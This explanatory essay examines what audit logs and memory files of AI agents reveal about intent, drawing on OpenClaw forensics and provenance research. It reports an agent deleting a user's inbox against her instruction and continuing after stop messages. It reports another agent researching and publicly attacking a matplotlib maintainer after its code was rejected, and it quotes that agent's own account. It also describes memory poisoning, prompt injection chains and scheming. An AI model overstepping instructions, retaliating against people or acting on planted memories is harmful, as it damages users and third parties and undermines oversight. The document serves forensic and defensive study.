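# What logs of an AI agent's memory can and cannot reveal about its intent

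## Memory operations, audit trails and intent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as sending an email or editing a file. Because the model keeps nothing from one job to the next, developers give agents a memory of notes and records outside the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). The agent can store, look up, edit, summarise and delete these notes and records, and each of these acts is a memory operation. Many systems also keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record of the operations for someone else to check later.

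An audit trail of an agent's memory could help explain why the agent acted, because it may show what the agent stored and when it retrieved it. Investigators could use the trail to reconstruct an incident, safety researchers to look for agents that hide their aims, and courts or regulators to decide who is responsible for a harm. All of them will at some point want to know the agent's intent, meaning the outcome it acted to bring about rather than outcomes it only foresaw. How much they can learn from a log depends on how the memory works and which parts of it the log records.

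### How an agent's memory works

At each step, a model works only from its context, the text that the surrounding software gives it, which includes instructions, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. Context is limited in size and temporary. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with a new one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes itself carry over between sessions. Both can end up in the same context.

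Note files are the simplest kind of memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, lists six commands: view, create, replace text, insert, delete and rename. The model only requests an operation; the developer's application carries it out and returns the result. The tool also adds a standing instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else. An agent that opened its notes just before a suspicious act may therefore have been following that instruction.

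Larger memories are searchable stores. The agent sends a query, and the store returns the entries that match it best by wording or by meaning. The results depend on the query, the ranking and the other entries in the store, so a note can stay in the store for months without ever reaching the agent's context.

Long jobs add another operation, compaction, which replaces a context that has grown too long with a summary. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, prompts the model to write "a handoff summary for another agent". The new context then contains only the original task prompt, the summary, and the latest action with its result. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance shows only later. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction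 dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example of a summary that recast a user's task as deleting promotional and spam emails and left out the constraint the user had attached.

An agent in that position can break a rule that is no longer in its context. The full transcript of the run would still contain the rule, so someone reading it from the start could easily mistake the violation for defiance.

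### What an audit entry contains

A useful log entry would give the time, agent, operation, item and session. Real systems record some of these. The source code of zeroclawlabs (version 0.6.9), an AI assistant written in Rust, defines an audit table whose seven columns hold the row number, operation, key (the name an item is stored under), namespace (a division of the store), session, time and free-form metadata. Six operations can appear in the table: store, recall (a search), get (a fetch by key), list, forget, and one that stores a batch of messages.

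An invented case shows what such a table captures. A company lets an agent file expense claims for its staff, and its auditors check a sample of the claims that arrive each Friday. On a Tuesday the agent stores a note: "audit samples are drawn on Fridays". The following Monday it searches its memory, gets the note back, and files a claim. The log would look roughly like this:

| Time | Operation | Key | Session | Metadata |
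|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 3 March, 14:10 | store | audit_timing | 41 | (empty) |
| Mon 9 March, 09:02 | recall | (empty) | 57 | query=filing expense claims |

The table omits the note's text, because a store row holds the key but not the content. The recall row includes the search words but not the results, so it doesn't show whether the search returned the note. No column identifies the agent. Filing a claim is not a memory operation, so the claim leaves no row, and an investigator would have to match this table against another log by time and session. If the agent had fetched the note by its key or deleted it, the row would not include the session either.

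The code has other gaps that a reader of the log would not see. The software writes each row before the operation runs and never adds the outcome, so a failed store looks the same as a successful one. If the row fails to save, the operation still runs. Logging is off unless the operator turns it on, and a built-in function deletes rows older than a chosen number of days.

Anthropic's hosted memory stores keep a history of changes to each memory but not of reads, which appear in a separate stream of session events as ordinary tool calls and results. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change creates a version that includes the memory's full text. Later edits cannot alter that version, though an operator can blank out an old version's content and leave the rest of the entry. Versions last 30 days, or longer if they are recent versions of a memory still in use. Anthropic's reference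 page *Memory Versions* says each version is labeled created, modified or deleted and identifies who made the change: an agent's session, a human user, an API key (a credential that lets a program call the service) or a service account. Anthropic's launch post, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, says developers can tell which agent and session a memory came from. The entry doesn't identify the person or key that started the session, so finding that out takes a second lookup.

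Some designers deliberately leave content out of their logs. The audit ledger of OpenClaw, a personal assistant, records identities, the order of events, actions and outcome codes, but never prompts or message bodies. According to its documentation, "absence of a row proves nothing", and this applies to many other products' logs too.

Researchers have put more effort into helping agents remember than into checking what they did with their memories. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents with lasting state. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieval, 88 with auditing, and only 27 with rollback, the undoing of decisions that a bad record caused.

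### Four questions about one action

"The agent looked up the audit schedule", "the agent was dodging the audit" and "the agent is scheming" are answers to different questions, but it is easy to move from one to the next.

*What happened?* The agent either filed a claim on Monday or it did not, and a complete log of tool calls settles the matter.

*What information was available?* A stored note is available to the agent only once it is in context, so an investigator needs the search results and the context as it stood after any compaction.

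*What was the agent trying to bring about?* This is the question of intent, and neither schema has a field for it.

A single dodged audit is not enough to identify an agent's standing goal. The agent might have dodged it to spare an employee some trouble, to get as many claims approved as it could, or because it evades oversight wherever it finds an opening. There is a mathematical proof that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's goals. A goal that a model pursues without disclosing it is a hidden objective. If the goal also conflicts with what developers or users want, and the model hides its pursuit of the goal from them, researchers call this scheming.

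### A counterfactual definition of intent

One way to test whether an agent intended an outcome is to ask whether it would still have acted had it expected the action not to produce that outcome. If it would not have, it intended the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) defined this idea mathematically in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refined it with AI systems in mind in *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

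Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the payout and only foresees the loss of the car.

The formal version assumes that an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, a number for how much it values what it expects to follow. The agent intended to affect a set of outcomes *O* by doing *a* if, for some alternative action *a′*,

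EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it)

and no smaller set of outcomes passes the same test. In words: hand the agent those outcomes in advance, and some other action becomes at least as good. Say the payout is worth 100 to Bob, the garage 30, and Alice's car nothing. Lighting the fire yields 70. Not lighting it, with the payout guaranteed, yields 100, so the payout passes. Not lighting it, with only the wreck of the car guaranteed, yields 0, so the car fails.

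The definition uses sets because people often have more than one reason for an action. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he wants both of them dead. If he were told that Rufus would die regardless, he would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if he were told that Sibella would die regardless, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. A test of one outcome at a time would conclude that he intended neither death. But if both deaths were certain regardless of what he did, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intended both. Tests of an AI agent can make the same mistake. An expenses agent that wanted to avoid the audit sample and also had another reason to file on Mondays might file on Monday whatever anyone told it about audits.

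The answer also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was no job, he intended both results, but if it was another job at the same pay, he intended only to impress her. Similarly, if the alternative was never filing, the expenses agent intended to get the employee's money back. If the alternative was filing on Friday, reimbursement doesn't explain the choice, because either day would bring it, and the explanation would have to be some other difference that filing on Monday makes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that intentions are therefore "model dependent" and that people may disagree about the right model.

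Intent also depends on beliefs. A different Louis, on his way to murder his uncle, loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Memory records bear on intent most directly as evidence of what the agent believed. If the note never reached the agent's context, and nothing else there mentioned the Friday sample, the agent can hardly have chosen Monday to avoid that sample.

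Ward and colleagues repaired a fault in the 2018 definition, which could credit an agent with intending an outcome it could not influence. They also gave a purely behavioural version, which tests whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed and doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities. One of their cases is a program trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the far right of the level. A log of those levels would show the program reaching the coin repeatedly. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still went on to the end of the level. It had not intended to get the coin, and no log of the original levels could have revealed this.

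The test is harder to interpret with language models. Asked whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When told that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get emergency help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and refused once the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach bomb-making. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the added sentence named the explosive, or the mention of C-4 may have shifted its balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the added sentence changed more than the outcome it was meant to hold fixed. The behavioural test provably matches an agent's own reasons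 only if the agent adapts optimally to every change, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet that condition.

This definition captures the "intention with which" someone acts, a sense of the word that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished and tied to the question "why?". Applying it to software means taking what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which explains and predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The stance works well when an observer already knows what a creature wants, because its actions then reveal what it believes. With language models, both beliefs and desires are uncertain, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls the resulting attributions "very underdetermined". The paper suggests that attribution may be easier for agents that act as well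 as talk, since their actions can contradict their words.

### Three readings of the Monday claim

One innocent explanation is that the expenses agent was scheduling its work. It checks its memory before every task, happened to retrieve the note, and clears the week's claims on Mondays. A guilty explanation is that it chose Monday to hide the claim from the auditors. A third is that someone else planted the note.

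The third reading is about where the note came from, so it can be true alongside either of the others. The table from zeroclawlabs has no author column, so it would be little help in testing this reading. In Anthropic's version history, an edit by a human user would appear under that user's ID. But a session's ID would not rule out planting, because the agent may have written the note itself after reading a hostile email. Ding and colleagues point out that poisoned memory can enter during one ordinary interaction and take effect long after the attacker has gone.

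If we set planting aside, we can compare the other two readings with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, or how many times likelier the evidence is on one reading than on the other. Suppose that one agent in a hundred in this position would be avoiding the audit, so the prior odds are 1:99. Suppose too that an avoiding agent would leave a log like this one nine times in ten, and a merely scheduling agent three times in ten. (An agent that picked its weekday at random would miss Friday four times in five, so the day alone is weak evidence.) The log is then three times likelier under avoidance, which raises the odds to 3:99, or a probability of about 3% that the agent was avoiding the audit.

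Suppose the store also holds a second note from Monday morning that reads "so this will not be sampled". If such a note is twenty times more likely with avoidance than without it, given everything already in the log, the odds of avoidance rise to 60:99, a probability of about 38%.

The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Their relative size is defensible because both readings predict much the same sequence of operations, while only one gives the agent much reason to write that sentence. The content of the note therefore moved the estimate far more than the sequence did. Even so, a 38% probability of guilt leaves innocence more likely, which matters a great deal to anyone screening thousands of logs. The sentence also shows only that the agent foresaw escaping the sample, just as Bob foresaw the loss of Alice's car.

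To establish intent rather than just foresight, someone has to vary the case. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes computing an "intention quotient" from the recorded trace. If the figure falls between a lower and an upper threshold, the evidence is treated as insufficient, and the procedure generates a fixed number of similar scenarios and averages over them. The result can still be inconclusive. The natural equivalent for a language model is a rerun test, in which the tester runs the model again from a recorded point with one item changed and sees whether its action changes. Here the tester could change "Fridays" to "Mondays" in the note. If the agent was clearing its weekly queue, it should still file on Monday, but if it was avoiding the sample, it should wait. Swapping one word is safer than telling the agent that its claim is exempt from audit, since a new sentence about audits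 might itself change the agent's behaviour, as the mention of C-4 did with GPT-4. But the tester needs the text of the note and the context in which the agent read it, and the seven-column table holds neither.

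## OpenClaw: what a personal assistant's files record

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It forwards each request to a language model, often one hosted by a company such as Google or Anthropic, and carries out the tool calls the model returns, which may run commands, control a browser or send email. It writes notes, settings and whole conversations to the owner's disk, although its audit ledger leaves out message content.

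Gruber and Hilgert (2026) catalogued these files for investigators in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, which they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They ran OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3 on Debian Linux inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire disk they could copy at any moment. They first read the source code to learn where the program might store data. Then they performed one action at a time, such as installing the program, sending a text or voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a subagent (a temporary helper for part of a task). After each action they copied the disk and compared it with the previous copy to find every file that had been created, deleted, renamed or altered. They filtered out the operating system's background changes, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they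 had typed in.

The researchers knew what they had done, so they could confirm where each trace is stored and what it contains. The method is less informative about motives, because none of the experiments gave the agent a known motive to recover.

### Five groups of evidence

Nearly everything specific to the agent sits in one hidden folder, named .openclaw, in the user's home directory. Gruber and Hilgert sort the contents into five "planes" and give each a nickname:

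- **Reasoning and cognition** ("the Brain"): the written reasoning that the model returned, and any switch from one model to another.
- **Identity and configuration** ("the DNA"): settings, credentials, and text files that set the agent's character and limits. One of these is SOUL.md, which describes its personality and values.
- **Knowledge and recall** ("the Memory"): notes, a profile of the user, and a search index.
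- **Communication** ("the Ears & Mouth"): messages, attachments, and the channels through which people could reach the agent.
- **Actions and effects** ("the Hands"): tool calls with their results, scheduled jobs, and tasks delegated to subagents.

The session transcript, a file with one entry per line, contains material from more than one of these groups. It holds the user's messages, the model's replies and reasoning, and each tool call with its result.

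Gruber and Hilgert tested whether the scheme would fit other systems by applying it to two lists of traces that other researchers had published, one for the ChatGPT mobile app and one for AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents. Everything specific to AI on both lists fitted into one of the scheme's groups. Gruber and Hilgert call the test preliminary, and it is a weak one because groups this broad would accommodate almost anything. The empty groups are more informative. AutoGen's agents reason and act, yet the AutoGen list had no entries for reasoning or actions. The earlier investigators had relied on traditional disk, memory and network forensics and had not considered those kinds of evidence, and AutoGen had dropped its runtime logging.

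### The memory traces

| Trace | What it holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Daily notes, one file per date | Things the agent saved, for instance when a user said "remember this" | Whether the agent read them later |
| MEMORY.md | Selected long-term notes | Earlier wordings of the file |
| Search index | Pieces of the memory files, stored so that the agent can search by meaning | Which pieces reached the model |
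| Session transcript | Messages, reasoning, tool calls and results | Text that OpenClaw inserted without a tool call |
| Compaction entry | The point at which a summary replaced older conversation | Why the summary left something out |

Daily notes and MEMORY.md reach the model by different routes, which affects how well a transcript shows what the agent knew. A standing instruction tells the agent to read the two most recent daily files at the start of a session. It has to open them with a tool, so the transcript should contain the call and the text it returned. OpenClaw itself inserts MEMORY.md into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, without a tool call. If the expenses agent had stored its line about Friday audit samples in MEMORY.md rather than a daily file, the line could have been in the model's prompt all day with no sign of it in the transcript.

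A separate metadata file can list which files OpenClaw inserted and how many characters each contributed. Gruber and Hilgert found that this list does not reliably persist, and it may reflect only the latest state of the session.

The transcript partly makes up for this because it records the text involved whenever the agent reads, writes or edits a file. An investigator can therefore recover earlier versions of a note that has since changed. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw keeps the transcript but adds a "deleted" marker and the time to its filename and removes it from the index.

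Compaction also leaves records. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program saves the summary in the session's history and uses it with the recent messages in later requests. Just before compaction, the program can also run a silent step in which the agent saves lasting notes to disk. Someone who suspects that a summary dropped a rule can therefore compare the summary with the earlier messages and check whether the agent saved the rule elsewhere.

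### Gaps in the files

The largest gap in OpenClaw's records is the context given to the model. The version that Gruber and Hilgert tested assembled this context from instructions, memory files and conversation for each request and did not save it. An investigator has to rebuild it from parts that may have changed since. That version also didn't explicitly log the list of tools available to the agent, although some runtime logs contained a usable copy.

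OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles* documentation now describes a "flight recorder" for each session that captures the prompt, system prompt and tools sent to the model, and notes whether the run went through compaction. A user can export this recording as a redacted bundle. Where a recording exists, an investigator has to guess much less about the model's context, except for whatever was redacted. OpenClaw can also send telemetry to an outside monitoring service, but this telemetry omits the text of prompts, responses and tool results unless the operator turns on each kind.

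Runtime logs trace the stages of each run. OpenClaw deletes any that are more than 24 hours old when the program starts or when someone changes the logging settings, so an investigator who restarts the assistant to look around may destroy evidence. If a tool call appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript, someone may have altered the transcript, but nobody can make this comparison once the log is gone. OpenClaw's documentation calls the transcript "append-only", which describes how the program writes to it. The owner can still edit the transcript, because it is an ordinary file on their machine.

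The transcript also doesn't record changes made outside the agent's tools, such as a person editing MEMORY.md or SOUL.md in a text editor. The file's modification time may show that something changed, but not what changed or who changed it.

OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning it receives from the company that runs the model. Gruber and Hilgert report that some models return their full reasoning as plain text, while the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries and an encrypted version of the original that an investigator cannot read.

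### Reasoning as a guide to intent

Gruber and Hilgert call reasoning traces "the closest approximation to reconstructing agent *intent*". They have a good case, because the traces can show how the agent interpreted a request, which options it considered and why it picked a tool. A passage in which the expenses agent weighed Monday against Friday would be better evidence of its intent than any number of retrieval entries. Even the summaries can help, since Gruber and Hilgert found those from Gemini 2.5 Flash "insightful and comprehensive".

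But they did not test the ranking, which would have required agents whose reasons were already known. They also cite evidence against taking the traces at face value: studies by model providers and independent researchers have found that models often fail to mention the cues that shaped their answers. When the user's machine receives a summary of the reasoning, the summary can leave out still more.

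The five groups sort traces by part of the system, not by how strongly they bear on motive. For example, a stored note reading "so this will not be sampled" would belong under knowledge, and a provider's two-line summary of the same session would belong under reasoning, but the note could easily be better evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

They also warn that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs "cannot guarantee a unique explanation" for what an agent did. In their experiments, identical requests sometimes produced different traces. When asked to set a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, a file of tasks that it checks periodically. The configuration files came out the same each time, but the reasoning, the choice of tools and the agent's own notes varied. The researchers attribute the variation to random sampling in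 the model, small differences in the assembled context, and outside services that respond differently at different times.

The reminder example shows that a missing scheduled job does not prove the agent ignored the request, and that two agents that left different traces may have been doing the same thing. Randomness alone doesn't make an agent's motives unknowable. If an agent took an action in seven of ten runs from the same starting point, an investigator could still ask what made the action so likely, though one replay wouldn't be enough to answer that question.

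### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how OpenClaw had deleted email from her personal inbox against her instructions. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced her posts, with a description of her screenshot, on his blog on 23 February (Willison, 2026). She wrote that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

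The screenshot shows the agent running deletion commands with its own comments. One reads "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, wrote "Do not do that" a minute later, then "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands until she ran to her Mac mini and killed the processes.

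The comments are good evidence of the agent's immediate aim. It was clearing out old mail and sparing the messages it had marked to keep, which looks more like overzealous tidying than an attempt to do damage. It is harder to tell whether the agent knew it lacked permission.

Yue's explanation is plausible because compaction readily drops instructions about what to leave alone. The compaction summary in her session transcript, read together with the messages after it, could confirm her explanation. If the order appears in neither, and OpenClaw did not insert it from a memory file, the agent no longer had it in its context. Finding the order in any of these places would show that her explanation is wrong. The posts that Willison reproduced include her conclusion but not the summary, so outsiders have to rely on her account.

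A second explanation is that a line in the files that set the agent's character told it to be proactive. When someone suggested that other instructions might have had this effect, Yue replied that she had already deleted all such lines she could find. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as adding, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet." A leftover line and a lost instruction could both have contributed. A copy of the disk from that evening would show whether a line about being proactive remained. If she made her deletions by hand, the transcript has no entry for them, and their timing has to be established from her memory and the files' modification times.

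A third possibility is that the agent still had the order and deleted the email anyway. The agent later told Yue that it had violated her instructions, but this apology is weak evidence that the order was in its context an hour earlier. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she had first asked the agent what happened, given that she had told it to wait for approval. If her question repeated the rule, the agent could confess to breaking it without remembering it.

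The agent then saved the rule in MEMORY.md as a permanent instruction to get approval. An investigator who later read the file without checking when the line was added could conclude that the agent had ignored a rule already in its long-term memory. The transcript can prevent that mistake because the agent made the edit with its own tools, and the entry for that edit has a timestamp.

Compaction does not easily explain why the agent kept going after the stop messages, which were only minutes old. The messages may not have reached the model. Gruber and Hilgert describe a session state in which new messages wait in a queue while the agent is busy. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a built-in command, but none of her messages was that word alone. Her chat app shows when she sent each message, but not when it reached the model. To learn whether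 the agent disregarded her messages, an investigator would need the order of entries in the transcript to see whether the model issued a deletion command after "Do not do that" entered its context.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Yue was present for her incident and had good reason to help explain it. In the other case from that month, the operator was anonymous and the target had to investigate from outside.

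An OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the task was meant for human contributors. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him for this and linked to it in the discussion of its code.

The agent also published an account of what it had done, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), which lists the steps under headings that include "Counterattack". By this account, the agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that he had won approval for a 25% speedup but rejected its own 36% one. It then wrote a "scathing" post and "made it a permanent public record". The commands it printed include a lookup of his profile, labelled "Research the target". It listed "Research is weaponizable" among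 its lessons, and its next step was to watch whether he "responds or doubles down".

Taken at face value, this account is much stronger evidence of purpose than a log of operations could be. It shows that public exposure was part of the plan rather than a side effect. The purpose of the exposure is less clear. Shambaugh thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, but the post also mentions fighting discrimination and building a case for the rights of AI contributors. Separating these aims would require knowing whether the agent would still have published the attack if another maintainer had accepted its code first.

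The source also warrants some caution because it is a public text, written after the event by an agent whose operator had told it to blog frequently about its work. Public records on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, confirm the submission, the comments and the published files. They don't show who looked up a profile, so the evidence for the research stage is the agent's own account.

#### Who decided to attack?

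Shambaugh investigated this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog. With help from a reader, he collected the account's GitHub activity, which ran day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in. He considered this pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

The activity pattern makes it unlikely that a person did all the typing. It is much weaker evidence against a person having sent one instruction, since an agent told to retaliate could have worked through the same 59 hours. Shambaugh later noted that the operator could have messaged the agent at any point during that period.

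The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that The Shamblog published, the operator described the project as a social experiment in which an agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software with little supervision. Typical messages to the agent were "what code did you fix?" and "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post in advance, and claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" after complaints came in. One sentence of the published denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

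Shambaugh then put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that its operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. Much of his evidence concerns whether a human wrote the posts. For instance, they read like machine writing and appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. Their apostrophes also differ from those in the operator's statement, which suggests that the operator wrote the statement in a separate program.

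The evidence against a directed attack is weaker. Shambaugh notes that the agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll very well, and that the operator came forward. The agent also said that its operator's guidance came only after the incident, but in the same exchange it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh thought the comment too confused to be strong evidence. His 75% is a reasonable judgement, though it relies heavily on a person he cannot identify.

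The session transcript would be far better evidence. It stores user messages with timestamps, and scheduled jobs have their own run history. An investigator could read everything that entered the session between the rejection and the attack. A message telling the agent to hit back would disprove the operator's denial. Without such a message, the denial would be much more credible, provided the transcript was complete and unedited. Runtime logs could help to check for edits, but they would have been lost if the program had restarted before the operator came forward. Shambaugh reported that he had no activity logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub.

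#### Who wrote the character file?

The operator did release the agent's SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction to have strong opinions, the line "Don't stand down", and a rule against being an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

The file makes a belligerent response to rejection easier to understand, but it doesn't show that those lines caused the attack. Testing that would require running the agent without them. It's also uncertain whether the agent was using this text. The agent had posted a copy that matched the operator's except for several missing lines at the end, but the operator could also publish on the agent's blog, so the two copies are not independent.

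In the account Shambaugh favours, either the operator or the agent could have written the combative lines. The operator may have written them without thinking about the result. Several have spelling mistakes and sound like a person. But the agent may have added them, since OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and other lines read like a model's prose. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" was added, and suggested that the agent had picked up ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Who wrote the lines would affect how much blame the operator deserves, and possibly legal responsibility.

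OpenClaw's files could have settled which lines of SOUL.md came through the agent. When an agent edits its own SOUL.md, the transcript records the new text and the time. A line in such an entry came through the agent, though an operator might have asked for it. If a line appears in the finished file with no matching edit in a complete set of transcripts, someone or something outside the agent's tools put it there. Shambaugh had publicly asked for the history of SOUL.md for this reason before the operator came forward, but he received only a single version of the file.

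The model providers could not easily have supplied the rest of the record, because the operator had switched the agent among several companies' models so that no one company could see everything it was doing. OpenClaw's transcript logs each change of model during a session, and probably only the operator's machine held the whole sequence.

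## Where a stored memory came from and whether it shaped an action

Scott Shambaugh asked for the history of SOUL.md because the finished file didn't show who had written its combative lines. Other stored memories raise the same problem. A record of where a memory came from and what changed it, called its provenance, can help show whether an agent came up with an aim itself or took it from an email, a web page or a user. But an agent may retrieve a memory and ignore it, so investigators also need a way to test whether the memory changed what the agent did.

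### Following one note

Suppose the expenses agent learned about the Friday audit samples from an email it read through a tool, then saved a note. A routine job later merged that note with others into a summary. On the Monday, a search returned the summary, the software around the model placed it in the context, and the agent filed a claim.

Text can lose its history each time software moves or rewrites it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the software make a record at every such transfer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, list similar fields for memory writes and retrievals. Applied to the expenses note, the two proposals come to roughly this:

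| Step | What to record | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Origin of the text, the tool call that fetched it, a trust label | Whether the claim came from the user or a stranger |
| Write | Writer, time, the pieces of text behind the note | Whether the agent copied the claim or inferred it |
| Summary | Notes merged, notes replaced, the label carried over | What the original notes were |
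| Retrieval | Query, entries returned, their sources | Whether the search found the note |
| Context | Memories and rules placed in the prompt, rules that compaction dropped | What the model had in front of it |
| Action | Tool, arguments, time, approval, inputs | Which texts could have affected the claim |

The log from zeroclawlabs covers little of this.

Shah and Kathrotia want the software around the model to write the records, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Each record includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the one before it, so a later edit or deletion breaks the chain. The records averaged 524 bytes in their tests, since the full text can be kept in a separate store with restricted access. The scheme doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite all the records, which would matter in a case like MJ Rathbun's.

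### A failure in five steps

Shah and Kathrotia illustrate the value of these records with a chain of failures:

1. An agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction.
2. The page is so long that it triggers compaction, and the summary drops a rule the user had set.
3. The agent saves content from the page in its memory.
4. In a later session the agent retrieves that memory and takes a prohibited action.
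5. The software restores the agent's files to an earlier state, but the server running the model keeps data from the session.

A log of tool calls from the later session would show the agent reading its memory and then doing something it shouldn't. With the full records, an investigator could trace the action through the memory to the web page and find the compaction that lost the rule. The agent would then look less like a rule-breaker and more like the target of an attack.

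The leftover data on the server is the hardest part to detect. To save work, servers keep the results of calculations on text they have already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of models in which this data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. An exact copy of the prompt would then not contain everything that influenced the model. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions where the server keeps its state after an aborted step.

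The chain is a thought experiment, and Shah and Kathrotia know of no benchmark that tests it from end to end. However, they tested their records on 240 runs, half of them with deliberate faults such as a lost rule, a memory with its source removed or an incomplete restoration. Tracing backward through the full records identified the exact step at fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% using tool-call logs and 10.8% using a standard format for tracing AI software.

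Since the same researchers designed both the faults and the records used to detect them, the 98.3% accuracy is probably higher than an investigator could expect in practice. A more informative result is that accuracy on the same runs fell to 48.3% when they removed only the fields that link each text to its sources.

### How rarely memory systems keep provenance

Ding and colleagues judged that 153 of the 435 works they surveyed dealt with provenance in some way, and that the main methods of consolidating memories lose it. They also found, from company documentation for products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, that users can often view, edit or delete a memory but can rarely see which earlier material it came from. This is a serious gap because users didn't write most of these entries. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries from real assistants' memories, 96% of which the system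 had created without the user's authorisation.

Wang and colleagues rated seven memory systems on how well they support provenance. All seven gave at least partial support when writing and retrieving memories. None fully supported handling conflicting memories or checking a memory against the evidence behind it. The researchers did the ratings themselves, without an independent second rater. They also found no reported protection against someone later altering the records in the tracing systems they reviewed.

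Consolidation is especially harmful when it keeps a claim but drops who made it. "An unknown sender wrote that samples are drawn on Fridays" becomes "samples are drawn on Fridays", and the agent may then treat a stranger's claim as established. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls this authority collapse. Shah and Kathrotia report finding it in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more troubling version, in which something the agent observed in an outside source comes to look like the user's own way of working.

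That paper proposes keeping provenance in system metadata, where the text of a memory cannot alter it, and giving each claim no more authority than its least trusted source. In one complete system that *When Memory Becomes Authority* tested, labels of this kind eliminated the unauthorised actions. But they can't restore information that consolidation left out, so an investigator also needs the notes from before consolidation.

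### Planted memories

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how often a document could plant a false memory about a user, and what happened in later sessions. They tested six models on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a preference it should respect, and in 200 it concerned actions with tools. They then placed 400 of the false memories in a store alongside harmless ones and began new sessions without the document, half of them on a related topic.

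The results varied widely between models:

| Stage | Memories about conversation | Memories about tool actions |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote the false memory | 64% to 99.8% | 6.5% to 97% |
| System retrieved it in a related session | 90% to 95% | 94% to 98% |
| Model used it in a related session, once retrieved | 42% to 85% | 60% to 89% |
| System retrieved it in an unrelated session | 3% to 8% | 13% to 18% |

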